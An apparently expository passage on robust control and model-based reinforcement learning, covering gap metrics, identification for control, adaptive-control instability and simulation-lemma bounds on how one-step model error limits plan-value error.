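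As in the linear case, 1/b is the loop's greatest amplification of disturbances, and a controller with margin b on the model stabilises every plant whose gap δ from the model is less than b. The reason takes only a few lines. Suppose a disturbance of size w acts on the real loop. The plant's input-output pair lies within δx of some pair that the model allows, where x is the size of the model's pair. The real loop therefore behaves like the model's loop with an additional disturbance of at most δx, so

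x ≤ (w + δx)/b, and hence x ≤ w/(b − δ).

The plant's signals are at most 1 + δ times as large as x, so the real loop amplifies disturbances by at most (1 + δ)/(b − δ). With b = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the amplification can rise from 2 to at most 2.75. Bian proves a general form of this bound in *Generalized Gap Metrics and Robust Stability of Nonlinear Systems*, using a second gap that Georgiou and Smith proposed. This second gap requires only a nearby model pair for every plant pair, with no causal map, so it is easier to check and never larger than the first.

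The argument does not use linearity, but the original theorem assumes that the plant and controller give zero output for zero input, and that the loop's amplification is finite. Many nonlinear loops do not meet the second condition.

### Why the size of the signals matters

In a linear loop, doubling a disturbance doubles every signal, so a test with small disturbances also covers large ones. This fails for an unstable plant dy/dt = y + u whose motor can only supply inputs u between −1 and 1. Once y exceeds 1, no available input can bring it back. No controller therefore has a finite amplification over all disturbances, so b is zero, even though many controllers work well near y = 0.

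Engineers can still use the theorem if they calculate the amplification on the model only for disturbances up to some size R. Model error acts as an extra disturbance, so the guarantee for the real loop covers a smaller range. French and Bian calculate that it covers disturbances up to (1 − δ/b)R, where δ is the gap and b is the margin. If the gap is half the margin, the guarantee covers disturbances up to R/2.

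Even when the gap is small, there can also be a danger that appears only far from a test's starting conditions. *Robustness in the graph topology of a common adaptive controller* (French, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2005) analyses a controller that applies u = −ky and increases its gain k at the rate y² until the output y dies away. Suppose the model is dy/dt = u and the real plant has an additional factor (M − s)/(M + s), which delays fast sine waves without changing their size. With M = 100, the ν-gap between the model and the plant is 0.02, as small as the gap between P1 and P3.

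In the model, y² + k² stays constant, so if k starts at zero, it settles at the initial size of y. On the real plant, a constant gain is stable only below M. If y starts at 10, the gain settles a little above 10 and the loop is stable. If y starts at 200, the gain climbs past 100 and the output begins to grow, which raises the gain further. French and colleagues proved that such loops are stable from sufficiently small initial states and diverge from sufficiently large ones. A constant disturbance, however small, also makes the real loop diverge eventually, because the output never settles at zero and the gain keeps rising.

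The same controller shows a weakness in the definition of b. If the plant is unstable, the controller must raise k to a stabilising value before the output can die away, so even a tiny disturbance produces a response of at least a certain size. The ratio of response to disturbance therefore has no upper limit, which makes b zero even though the loop tolerates some model error. To handle this, French and Bian bound the response by γ times the disturbance plus a constant bias β, and prove a stability theorem using that bound. Bian also uses a bias to account for initial states. With it, changing the initial state of a linear system with an added bounded nonlinearity affects neither stability nor the margin.

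The gap needs one more extension for systems that change over time. Khong and Cantoni, in *Time-varying generalisations of the gap and ν-gap metrics induce the same topology*, compute the gap for signals that begin at a given time and take the worst value over all starting times. They do the same for the margin, and the stability theorem holds for linear plants. To apply it, an engineer must know how the plant will change, because a test today does not bound the gap for a signal that starts next year.

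### Estimating the ν-gap by experiment

Guerrero and colleagues estimate the ν-gap without first fitting a model of the unknown plant. Their method repeats an experiment and redesigns the input each time:

1. The engineer applies a random input to the plant and to the model, and records both outputs.
2. A computer takes the Fourier transforms of the input and outputs, which split them into sine waves, and calculates the fraction in the ν-gap formula at each frequency.
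3. It multiplies each component of the input by the corresponding fraction, rescales the result to size 1, and uses it as the next input.
4. After the last round, the size of the new input before rescaling is the estimate.

If the fraction is 0.2 at one frequency and 0.1 at another, ten rounds increase the first component relative to the second by a factor of 1,024. The input therefore approaches a pure sine wave at the frequency where the two systems differ most under feedback. This would lead an engineer with the motor model P1 away from slow step tests and towards the fast motion that P1 gets wrong.

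The computer must check the winding-number condition separately. After the first ten rounds, it combines the data from those rounds to trace the relevant curves and count how many times each winds around zero. It uses the early rounds because the later inputs contain too few frequencies. If the counts differ, it stops and sets the ν-gap to 1.

Guerrero and colleagues tried the method on simulated gas turbines with published parameters. The input was the fuel valve's position and the output was the power generated. In one test, the model came from a 162-megawatt turbine and the "real" plant from a 172-megawatt one. The model and the plant differed most at about 2.7 radians per second. The average estimate over 100 runs settled after about 60 rounds near the true gap of 0.2172. A controller with a margin above 0.2172 on the model would therefore be guaranteed to stabilise the 172-megawatt turbine.

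Another test compared two General Electric turbines of about 294 and 88 megawatts, to see whether a controller tuned for the larger could also control the smaller. The gap estimate approached 0.3323 after about 100 rounds. Guerrero and colleagues consider the transfer plausible but note that guaranteeing it would require separately estimating the controller's margin on the larger turbine. In a textbook example, the second plant had 1.8 times the gain of the first and a one-sample delay. The fraction peaked at 0.9308, but the winding-number check failed, so the ν-gap is 1.

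Sixty rounds of the procedure would take seven and a half hours on a real turbine, since each simulated round used 9,000 samples at intervals of 0.05 seconds, or seven and a half minutes. Guerrero and colleagues nevertheless intend the method for plants where the operator permits only small variations in power. The on-site tuning campaign they hope to avoid takes one to three days.

The analysis assumes noise-free linear plants with one input and one output, although the simulations included noise. Without noise, the estimate is an average of the fractions, weighted by the energy in the input, so it can approach the largest fraction only from below. Stopping early therefore makes the plant look closer to the model than it is.

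### Data that can reject a model but not certify it

The same asymmetry appears when engineers test a model against noisy data. In *On validating closed-loop behaviour from noisy frequency response measurements*, Date and Cantoni start with a controller that already stabilises both the model and the plant. They measure the closed loop at a set of frequencies and assume limits on the noise and on how sharply the response can vary. They then use optimisation to find, among the plants that could have produced the measurements, the one nearest to the model. The distance between that plant and the model is a lower bound on the distance between the real plant and the model, because the method attributes as much of the discrepancy as possible to noise.

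For any controller that stabilises both systems, the two closed loops must differ by at least the lower bound at the frequency in question, so a large bound gives the engineer reason to look for a better model. A small bound proves little, because the true distance can be larger. In Date and Cantoni's example, with 25 frequencies and 10 per cent noise, the bound exceeded 0.14 at low frequencies, and the controller's margin on the model was 0.22. The true distance, calculated from the formulas for the two plants, peaks at about 0.30, which is above that margin. An engineer who mistook 0.14 for the distance would have wrongly concluded that the theorem guarantees stability, although this loop happens to be stable.

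Padoan, Coulson and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral uncertainty quantification for data-driven control*, compare systems over a limited time instead. All the trajectories of a given length that a linear system can produce form a flat subspace. A sufficiently varied recording, cut into overlapping windows, contains enough trajectories to span it. The finite-time gap is the sine of the largest angle between two such subspaces. It is also a worst-case relative error, so if the gap is 0.1, every trajectory of one system lies within 10 per cent of some trajectory of the other.

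They used the gap to monitor a simulated system that switches between two modes. The controller planned directly from a matrix of recorded trajectories, each seven steps long. Whenever the gap between that matrix and the latest data exceeded 0.3, the controller replaced the matrix with the latest data. The simulation began with data from the wrong mode, and the output missed its target until about step 22, when the latest data included enough from the right mode. A controller that kept the original data tracked the target poorly until step 40, when the system happened to switch to the mode in which those data had been recorded.

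As the windows lengthen, the finite-time gap approaches a value no greater than the classical gap, so a small finite-time gap does not guarantee that the classical gap is small. Noise, by contrast, makes similar systems look far apart. The noise in the simulation had a standard deviation of only 0.0001.

### Choosing which robot to learn from

Roboticists have also used the ν-gap to decide which robot's experience to reuse. In *Experience Selection Using Dynamics Similarity for Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning Between Robots*, Sorocky, Zhou and Schoellig (2020) wanted a Crazyflie quadrotor to follow hand-drawn paths more accurately. They had neural networks trained on five other quadrotors, two of them simulated, to predict which command would produce a desired motion. Each quadrotor flew back and forth along sine waves under its own tracking controller. From these flights they estimated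 the largest value of the ν-gap fraction between 0.1 and 5.4 radians per second. They then flew the Crazyflie on 15 trajectories with help from each network in turn.

| Source of the network | Distance from target | Reduction in tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Crazyflie, 31 grams | 0.07 | 67.2% |
| Crazyflie simulator | 0.19 | 66.2% |
| Parrot ARDrone 2.0 | 0.44 | 57.9% |
| ARDrone simulator | 0.48 | 52.1% |
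| Parrot Bebop 2 | 0.52 | 12.3% |

The distances ranked the sources correctly before anyone had tried the networks on the target. They did not predict the size of the benefit, which hardly changed between distances of 0.07 and 0.19 but fell by 40 percentage points between 0.48 and 0.52. Sorocky and colleagues had no threshold below which a transfer was sure to help, and they point out that the ν-gap was developed for linear systems. With five sources and one target, the result supports using the distance to choose among candidate sources, but not to certify that any one of them will help.

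### What a large world model lacks

A nonlinear system has no single frequency response to compare, because a sine wave sent into it produces other frequencies too, and the response depends on the wave's size. For a robot whose world model predicts camera images, an engineer could linearise the robot and the model around one posture, but the resulting distance would apply only near that posture. The nonlinear gap isn't limited in this way, but it depends on the worst of all possible signals, and experiments can try only some of them.

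Units are much harder to choose when the observations are images. The gap combines actions and observations into a single size, and the obvious way to compare images is by the difference between their pixels. By that measure, a flickering lamp could count for more than a misplaced obstacle. Rescaling a motor's input and output was enough to reverse which of two plants was nearer to P1, and a camera image has thousands of values to weight.

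The theorem also requires the same controller on the model and on the plant. A planner with a frozen model meets this requirement because it is a fixed rule for turning observations into actions. But its actions can jump. A tiny change in an image may make the planner pass an obstacle on the left instead of the right, and then the ratio of response to disturbance has no upper bound. French and Bian's bias term might allow for such jumps if their effects stay bounded. If the agent keeps learning while it acts, the rule changes, and the adaptive controller above shows how such changes can cause instability on a plant only 0.02 from the model.

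The margin b is also missing. To estimate it, a developer could run the planner inside its own world model, inject disturbances and record the largest amplification. This search may miss the worst disturbance, so it tends to overestimate b, while experiments of the kind Guerrero and colleagues propose tend to underestimate the distance. Both errors make the planner look safer than it is when the distance is compared with b.

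The comparison itself carries over to nonlinear systems and learned models, because it does not depend on sine waves or linear plants. It requires the model's error, measured in the same units as the margin of the loop that uses the model, to be smaller than that margin. In the earlier choice between two routes, the margin is the difference between the predicted times, and the choice is right if the errors on the two routes differ by less than that. For the model that led to the slower route, the margin was half a minute and the errors differed by 2.5 minutes.

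## Should a model be fitted to predict, or fitted to the controller that will use it?

If only part of a model's error can harm a feedback loop, an engineer can try to fit the model so that its errors fall where they do no damage. Control engineers call this identification for control, where "identification" means fitting a model to measurements. *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) introduces the subject with a plant G0 = 1/(s + 1) and a model G = 1/s. The model predicts the plant's response to a unit step very badly, because its output rises forever while the plant's settles at 1.

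Under the feedback u = K(r − y), the plant becomes K/(s + 1 + K) and the model becomes K/(s + K). With K = 100, the plant settles at 0.99 of the target and the model at 1.00, both with time constants of about 10 milliseconds, so the model works well for designing a high-gain controller. With K = 0.1, the plant settles at 0.09 of the target within a few seconds, but the model predicts that the output will rise slowly to the target.

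Gevers took the idea from a 1989 paper by Robert Skelton, an aerospace engineer at Purdue University. In *Sensitivity, Optimal Scaling, and Minimum Roundoff Errors in Flexible Structure Models*, a tutorial on the same theme, Skelton points out that a steel plate is a rigid body under small forces but bends under large ones. The controller sets the forces, so it also determines whether the rigid model is valid.

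One of Skelton's examples compares the models 1/(s + 1) and 1/(εs + 1), where ε can be any positive number. The designer wants to minimise the integral of y² + ρu², where ρ is the weight on control effort. Both models lead to exactly the same controller, u = −Ky with K = −1 + √(1 + 1/ρ), even when ε = 0.001 and the second model responds a thousand times faster than the first. The two models predict very different values of the integral, so the modelling error would matter to a designer who had to guarantee a certain level of performance.

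### What a least-squares fit weighs

The usual way to fit a model is to take a family of models G(θ), where θ stands for the adjustable numbers, and pick the θ that predicts the recorded outputs with the smallest average squared error.

A fitted model can have two kinds of error. Variance error comes from noise and shrinks as data accumulate. Bias error arises when the model family is too simple to contain the plant, and more data cannot remove it. Engineers often accept bias to get a simpler controller, because a controller calculated from a model is usually about as complex as the model.

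The input determines where the bias falls. If the computer predicts the output from the inputs alone, the error at each moment is (G0 − G)u plus noise. The average square of a signal equals the sum of its power over all frequencies, so with plenty of data the fit minimises

∫ |G0 − G|² Φu dω

where Φu is the power of the input at frequency ω. Noise that is unrelated to the input only adds a constant. The fit therefore works hardest at frequencies where the input is strong and where the plant's response is large enough for errors to be large too.

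Suppose an engineer fits a model of the form g/s to the plant 1/(s + 1). If the input is a single sine wave of frequency ω, the best value of g is ω²/(1 + ω²). A slow wave of 0.1 radians per second gives g = 0.0099, and a fast wave of 10 radians per second gives g = 0.99. Each is the best fit to its own data. To place the closed-loop pole at −100, the engineer sets the feedback gain K to 100/g, which is about 101 with the fast data and about 10,000 with the slow data. The gain from the slow data makes the real loop a hundred times faster than intended, and any small lag that the engineer neglected could then make it unstable.

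### Putting the controller into the criterion

An engineer who cares about the closed loop needs the closed loop of the model to match that of the plant. Subtracting one from the other gives

G0C/(1 + G0C) − GC/(1 + GC) = C(G0 − G) / ((1 + G0C)(1 + GC))

The right-hand side is the ordinary model error, G0 − G, multiplied by a weight that depends on the controller. Both brackets in the denominator are large where the loop gain is high, so the weighted error is nearly zero there. Near the frequency where the loop gain falls to one, a bracket can be close to zero, which makes the weighted error grow.

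The weighting can be strong, as it is for the motor model P1 and the plant P2, which has two lags that P1 neglects. In open loop, their responses differ by 3.5 at 1 radian per second and by 2.7 at 41 radians per second, so the two errors look about equally serious. With a feedback gain of 0.8, the difference shrinks to 0.0009 at 1 radian per second and grows to more than 20 at 41 radians per second.

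Data recorded under feedback already include most of this weighting. If the controller C is running and the target is r, the plant's input is Cr/(1 + G0C), so the input's spectrum contains the factor C/(1 + G0C), which the engineer cannot calculate because G0 is unknown. The remaining factor, 1/(1 + GC), depends only on the model and the controller, so the engineer can apply it to the recorded data as a filter. If there is no noise and the target has equal power at every frequency, least squares on the filtered data minimises the closed-loop error.

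The table applies this to the model g/s. The last row uses 1/s as the model in the filter.

| Data from the plant 1/(s + 1) | Fitted g |
|---|---|
| Slow sine wave as the input | 0.0099 |
| Fast sine wave as the input | 0.99 |
| Both waves as the input, equal in size | 0.010 |
| Both waves as the target, under feedback with K = 100 | 0.020 |
| The same feedback data, filtered | 0.98 |

Feedback makes the fast part of the input about ten times as large as the slow part, but this alone hardly changes the fit because the slow errors are so large. The filter removes the slow errors, which is appropriate because feedback will correct them anyway. Reinforcement-learning researchers have tried a related idea, using training losses that count only the errors that affect value.

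### The controller depends on the model

The procedure is circular because it needs data recorded under the new controller, which the engineer can calculate only after fitting the model. The filter also depends on the model. *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design* (Gevers, 2000) gives a formula in which θ appears in the model, the filter and the recorded signals. Standard fitting methods can adjust θ only in the model.

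In the early 1990s, several research teams independently developed the same workaround. The engineer records data with the present controller running, fits a model to the filtered data, designs a new controller from that model, and repeats the cycle with the new controller. Companies quickly adopted the method, which gave process engineers a reason to leave their controllers on during experiments, as they had always preferred to do.

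The cycle does not in general converge to the best controller that the model family can provide. Hjalmarsson and colleagues proved this in 1995 for a simple type of design. Each fit treats the recorded signals as fixed, although a different model would have led to a different controller and therefore to different signals. As a result, reducing the error under the old controller may not reduce it under the new one. Gevers reports that in practice most of the improvement came in the first few rounds, and that loops typically diverged only when engineers continued beyond those rounds.

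Hjalmarsson's analysis also led to a method that uses no model. Iterative feedback tuning runs experiments on the plant to estimate how a small change in each controller setting would affect performance, then adjusts the settings. The chemical company Solvay used it to tune the temperature control of a distillation column, and after six rounds the control error had fallen by 70 per cent. The method avoids the circular step because it measures performance directly, but the plant has to run every intermediate controller, and each one has to be stable.

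### Small, checked changes

A safer version of the cycle limits how much the controller can change in one round. In *Identification and Validation for Robust Control*, Gevers uses the stability theorem for the ν-gap with the roles of plant and controller exchanged. If the present loop has a stability margin b, any new controller whose ν-gap from the present one is less than b also stabilises the plant. The engineer knows both controllers exactly, so only b has to be estimated from measurements on the running loop. A safety factor allows for error in that estimate.

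For P2 with a gain of 0.2, the margin is 0.339 when the engineer counts the gain as part of the plant. The rule then permits any gain up to about 0.42, half the true limit of 0.84. The engineer can then measure the margin again and raise the gain again.

If the best controller for the new model is too far from the current one, the engineer can move part of the way towards it. For the common design criteria, Gevers describes a path between the two controllers along which every step improves performance on the model. The guarantee for the real plant covers only stability, and it fails if the measured margin exceeds the true margin by more than the safety factor.

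### Refitting while acting

Adaptive controllers adjust themselves continuously instead of in rounds. By 1980, control theorists had proved that several such designs were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew how many more poles than zeros the plant had, but a single neglected lag makes that count wrong.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested one of these designs on the plant

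2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The designer's model contains only the first factor. The second describes a fast, heavily damped motion that would hardly show in a step test. The controller has two adjustable gains, one on the target and one on the measured output. It changes each gain at a rate proportional to the product of the tracking error and the signal that the gain multiplies. By the Routh–Hurwitz test, the loop is stable with a fixed feedback gain of up to about 17, and the simulations started at 0.65.

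In one simulation, the target was constant and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t affected the measured output. The output seemed to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but the feedback gain kept drifting upwards until the loop became unstable. The disturbance appears both in the error and in the signal that the gain multiplies, so their product has a nonzero average, which the controller adds up indefinitely. A constant disturbance had the same effect. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to instability varies inversely with the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, so halving that disturbance makes the loop last four times as long.

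A target oscillating at 16.1 radians per second caused instability in another way. The controlled plant lags by 180 degrees at that frequency, and the adaptation increased the error instead of reducing it. At 8 radians per second, the lag was 133 degrees and the simulated loop remained stable.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence. They reported the same problem in other designs, including self-tuning regulators, which refit a model as they run. When the work appeared in a journal in 1985, an editor wrote that it had spurred much discussion for years and added a commentary by Åström. The simulations show that a proof of stability can fail completely when the plant lies outside the model family, even if the loop seems to work well for a long time, but they do not show that every form of learning during operation is unsafe.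 The iterative schemes avoid part of this danger by holding the controller fixed while they collect each batch of data, so the engineer can check the loop before changing the controller.

### When the model family contains the plant

If the model family contains the plant, fitting for prediction works much better. The simplest approach is certainty equivalence, in which the engineer fits a model and designs the controller as if the model were exact. A small example shows how much performance this loses in linear-quadratic control, where the plant is linear and the objective is a sum of squares.

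Let the real plant be dy/dt = y + u, where y grows without bound if there is no control, and let the cost be the integral of y² + u²/3, starting from y = 1. The engineer knows the form of the equation but has to estimate the coefficient of y, whose true value is 1. For an estimate a, the optimal controller is u = −Ky with K = a + √(a² + 3). On the real plant, this controller's cost is (1 + K²/3)/(2(K − 1)).

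| Estimate a | Error | Gain K | Cost on the real plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.85 | 1.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.71 | 1.008 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.37 |
| −0.9 | 1.9 | 1.05 | 13.2 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | unlimited |

Doubling a small error quadruples the extra cost, from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent. The cost curve is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the gain adds very little to the cost, and the extra cost grows with the square of the error. Mania, Tu and Recht proved a general version of this in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019). Once the parameter error is below a threshold, the extra cost is at most proportional to the square of that error. With ordinary least squares, four times as much data halves the typical parameter error, which cuts the extra cost to about a quarter.

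In the example, stability sets the threshold. The real loop is stable only while K is above 1, and K falls to 1 when the estimate is wrong by 2. If control effort is penalised very heavily, the best gain is close to 2, the loop returns to zero half as fast, and an error of 0.5 is enough to bring K down to 1. The threshold can be very small when the controller also has to estimate the state. In Doyle's plant, an actuator 0.01 per cent too strong could destabilise the loop.

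Lowering the penalty on control effort raises the gain, which makes this loop more tolerant of a wrong coefficient. With P2, however, a higher gain exposed the neglected lags. Skelton conjectured that a controller optimised on any imperfect model will destabilise the real plant if the designer sets the penalty on control effort low enough. The square law does not contradict this conjecture, because it assumes a plant with the same form as the model, and real machines always have dynamics that the model leaves out.

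### Experiments that measure what the task needs

Some parameter errors affect the controller more than others. In Skelton's pair of models, the optimal controller depends on the steady-state gain but not on the time constant. An engineer designing that controller should use the experiment to measure the gain, which requires only a constant input. Part of a general-purpose experiment would go to measuring the time constant.

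In 1986, Gevers and Lennart Ljung looked for the experiment that minimises the expected loss in control performance due to errors in the fitted model, assuming that the model family contains the plant. For a controller meant to minimise output variance, the best experiment is to record data with the optimal controller running. Later work expressed many such problems as minimising a weighted sum of parameter variances, where the weights reflect how much each error affects the task. *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2021) also aims to reduce only the errors that matter to the task.

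The best experiment for modelling a plant depends on how the plant behaves, which the engineer does not yet know. Engineers therefore commonly run a short, ordinary experiment first and use the rough model it produces to design a second one. Gevers reports significant savings from this two-step procedure on two benchmark problems, one in process control and one with a flexible structure. These savings matter because model development often accounts for an estimated 75 per cent of the cost of an advanced control project.

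### Fitting only models that a controller can stabilise

Another approach keeps the least-squares criterion but restricts which models can be fitted. In *Learning Stabilizable Dynamical Systems via Control Contraction Metrics*, Singh, Sindhwani and colleagues (2018) required that every trajectory a nonlinear model can generate have a feedback controller able to bring nearby states back to it. They reasoned that if the real robot has this property, models without it are not worth considering. They searched for the model together with a certificate of the property, which is a measure of distance under which feedback can always bring nearby states closer to the trajectory.

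They tested this on a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables and two inputs. For each of 120 starting points, a planner used the model to find a path to a stable hover, and a feedback controller then tried to follow that path on the true dynamics. With 100 training samples, models fitted by ordinary least squares, with or without a penalty on large coefficients, produced many unstable flights. The constrained model produced one, which strayed from its path but did not crash. With 250 samples or more, the constrained model produced none, while ordinary least squares still produced unstable flights with 1,000.

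Every flight without feedback crashed, regardless of which model produced the plan. Singh and colleagues also warn against the standard practice of choosing the strength of the penalties by how well the model predicts held-out data. Their evidence comes from a single simulated vehicle, and they enforced the condition at only 2,400 points. The condition applies to the model, so meeting it does not prove that the controller will stabilise the real robot.

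### Designing for a set of models

An engineer can also fit the model for prediction, estimate how wrong it might be, and design a controller that works for every plant within that range. This approach is prominent in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a review of work that combines machine learning with control. For each family of methods, the review lists how engineers describe the error and which controllers can use that description. Least squares gives bounds on the coefficients of a linear model, which suit robust linear-quadratic design. For neural networks, engineers use either approximate probabilities or bounds that assume a limit on how sharply the function can change. Gaussian processes, which estimate a probability distribution over possible functions, give probabilistic bounds that a planner can use to keep the plant away from a constraint.

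How an engineer collects the data still matters, because it determines the shape of the set of plausible models. In a simulation Gevers describes, the model family contained the plant, and the plant was stable under constant feedback gains up to 2.2. Each run used 1,000 samples to find a set of models that should contain the plant with 95 per cent probability, and then the largest gain that would stabilise every model in the set. This gain averaged 1.36 over 100 runs with open-loop data, and 2.04 with data recorded under feedback with the same output variance.

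Both kinds of data described the same plant, but the errors left after fitting to the feedback data mattered less to the controller. This result depends on the model family containing the plant. For example, an engineer who fitted P1's parameters to data from P2 could shrink the region with more data, but the region would never include P2. The review gives a similar warning about Bayesian linear regression, which becomes overconfident if the chosen functions cannot represent the real dynamics.

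## How far does one-step prediction error bound the value of a plan?

A theorem from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from rewards, uses a bound on a model's one-step prediction error to bound its error in estimating the value of a whole plan. The theorem applies to nonlinear and random systems.

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward r between 0 and R. The next state is drawn from a distribution P that depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so a planner that replans at every step with a frozen model is also a policy. The value J of a policy is its average total reward over H steps. A world model replaces P and r with estimates P̂ and r̂, which give a predicted value Ĵ.

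### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced the theorem in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* as a step in a proof about exploration. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state and treats a state as known once its counts are high enough. It plans with a model of only the known states, in which every move to an unknown state leads to a dead end without reward. Their simulation lemma gives the accuracy needed for the agent to rely on such a plan. If every estimated transition probability and average reward is accurate enough, the model predicts the value of any policy to within a chosen tolerance.

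The bound requires extremely accurate probabilities. With N states, T steps, a largest possible total reward G and a tolerance ε, the error allowed in each probability is on the order of (ε/(NTG))². For 1,000 states, 50 steps and a total reward of up to 50, predicting the total to within 1 point requires probabilities accurate to about 10⁻¹³, ignoring constant factors. This was enough for Kearns and Singh, who only needed the requirement to grow polynomially. Later versions measure the error of the whole next-state distribution at once, which removes the number of states from the bound.

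### An exact identity for the error

Those versions follow from an identity that Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove for a fixed number of steps. One way to derive it is to imagine episodes that begin in the real world and finish inside the model. Let W(k) be the average total reward when the first k steps happen in reality and the rest in the model. Then W(0) is the prediction Ĵ, and W(H) is the real value J. Going from W(k) to W(k + 1) moves a single step from the model into reality, which changes the average total by the average of

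r − r̂ + (P − P̂)V̂

where V̂ is the reward that the model predicts for the rest of the episode, starting from the next state. The expression (P − P̂)V̂ stands for the average of V̂ under the real next-state distribution minus its average under the predicted one. Adding up all H changes gives

J − Ĵ = sum over all steps of the average of [r − r̂ + (P − P̂)V̂]

Each average is over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes in the real world, because every step before the switch is real. An error in a state the policy never reaches therefore contributes nothing. In states it reaches, a wrong prediction of the next state matters only as far as it changes V̂.

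Suppose a machine earns 1 point per step and never breaks. The model has the rewards right but gives the machine a 1 per cent chance of breaking down for good at each step. Over 50 steps the real total is 50, while the model predicts 39.5. The first step contributes 0.39 to the difference, because the model predicts 38.9 points of later reward if the machine survives that step and gives a 1 per cent chance of losing them all. The last step contributes nothing, because no reward follows it. The contributions from all 50 steps add up to the full difference of 10.5.

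### From the identity to a bound

The bound comes from replacing each term with its largest possible size. Let e_r be the largest error in the reward. Let e_p be the largest total variation distance between P and P̂, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. At worst, the model has shifted a share e_p of the probability from the best next state to the worst. With n steps left, those two states can differ in value by at most nR. The number of steps left falls from H − 1 to 0 over the episode, and these numbers add up to H(H − 1)/2, so

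|J − Ĵ| ≤ H·e_r + H(H − 1)/2 · R·e_p

If a model predicts rewards exactly and has a total variation error of 0.01 per step, its estimate of a 50-step plan's value, with each reward between 0 and 1, can be off by at most 1,225 × 0.01 = 12.25 points out of 50. At an error of 0.04, the bound is 49 points, almost the full range of possible values.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that this argument overcounts, because it lets the model misplace a fresh share e_p of the probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100 per cent. They tracked what the real and predicted distributions still have in common. If every step preserves at least 1 − e_p of the overlap, then at least (1 − e_p)^t remains after t steps, and only the rest can earn a different reward. With exact rewards, the bound becomes

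R·[H − (1 − (1 − e_p)^H)/e_p]

The machine example reaches this limit exactly, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

| Total variation error per step | Older bound, out of 50 | Tight bound, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 12.25 | 10.5 |
| 0.04 | 49 | 28.2 |
| 0.1 | 122.5 | 40.1 |

For tasks with no fixed end, designers usually discount future rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much, with γ slightly below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total is at most 1/(1 − γ). The standard lemma limits the error to e_r/(1 − γ) + γe_p/(1 − γ)². The tight form is

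1/(1 − γ) − (1 − e_r)/(1 − γ(1 − e_p))

With γ = 0.99, exact rewards and e_p = 0.01, the standard lemma bounds the value error at 99 out of a possible 100, and the tight form bounds it at 49.7. Lobel and Parr point out that model error acts like heavier discounting, as if the episode had an additional chance e_p of ending at every step.

The error grows more slowly when only the final state counts. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers plans that receive one score between 0 and 1 at the end. The error in the predicted score is then at most H·e_p, plus any error in the scoring. With H = 50 steps and a one-step error e_p of 0.01, the first term is still half the scale, which is one reason planners keep their rollouts short. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that the dependence on the horizon is tight, so improvement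 has to come from how developers train the model.

### Why regret involves two policies

A correct value for one policy does not show that the planner chose well. Regret compares the chosen policy with the best one, and it splits into three parts:

J(best) − J(chosen) = [J(best) − Ĵ(best)] + [Ĵ(best) − Ĵ(chosen)] + [Ĵ(chosen) − J(chosen)]

If the planner has found the policy with the highest predicted value, the middle bracket cannot be positive, so the regret is at most the model's error on the best policy plus its error on the chosen one. In the 50-step case with an error of 0.01, this bound is 21 points. Above an error of about 0.032, the bound exceeds 50 points, the largest possible regret, and so is uninformative.

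A one-step example by Zhu and colleagues shows that neither error can be left out. One action earns 2β and the other earns nothing, but the model predicts β for both. The model is wrong by β on each action, and a planner that breaks the tie by choosing the worse action loses 2β.

The agent can measure the model's error on the policy it chose by running that policy, but it can't measure the error on the policies it rejected this way. In another of their examples, the model predicts that every opening action leads to a state without reward. The agent takes an action for which this is true and receives nothing. The model's on-policy error, which is its error averaged over the states and actions the agent visits, is zero, even though an action the agent never tried would have earned the full reward.

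Adding the two errors can also be too pessimistic. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) subtract the identity for one policy from the identity for another. Any error the two policies share then cancels, just as a model that was 5 minutes wrong about both routes still picked the faster one. They tested this on two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure, with 45 policies for each and rollouts of 500 steps. For pairs of policies from the same training run, the error in the predicted difference was 67 per cent of their combined errors for the cheetah and 11 per cent for the walker.

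For the walker, errors cancelled more between closely related policies, as expected because such policies tend to visit the same states. For the cheetah, however, the errors of policies from different runs cancelled slightly better. A developer therefore cannot assume that two policies' errors will cancel just because the policies are related.

### When the average comes from other data

The bounds above require either the largest one-step error anywhere or the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits. A developer usually has passive prediction error, which is the average over the recorded data. Substituting this for the average over the policy's visits is a change of measure, and the bound then no longer holds in general.

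Suppose an action appears in one record out of 1,000, and the model is completely wrong about it but exact about everything else. The model's average total variation error on the recordings is then 0.001. If that were also its largest error anywhere, the 50-step bound would be only 1.2 points. But under a policy that always takes this action, the model's error is 1 at every step.

To restore the bound, the developer has to assume coverage, which means that no combination of state and action is more than c times as frequent under the policy as in the data. The on-policy error is then at most c times the average error on the data. In the example, c is 1,000, so the limit rises back to 1. If the recordings never include the action, c is infinite, and no average error on the data, however low, limits the on-policy error. Researchers who study learning from fixed batches of data make a similar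 assumption, called concentrability, for every policy under consideration.

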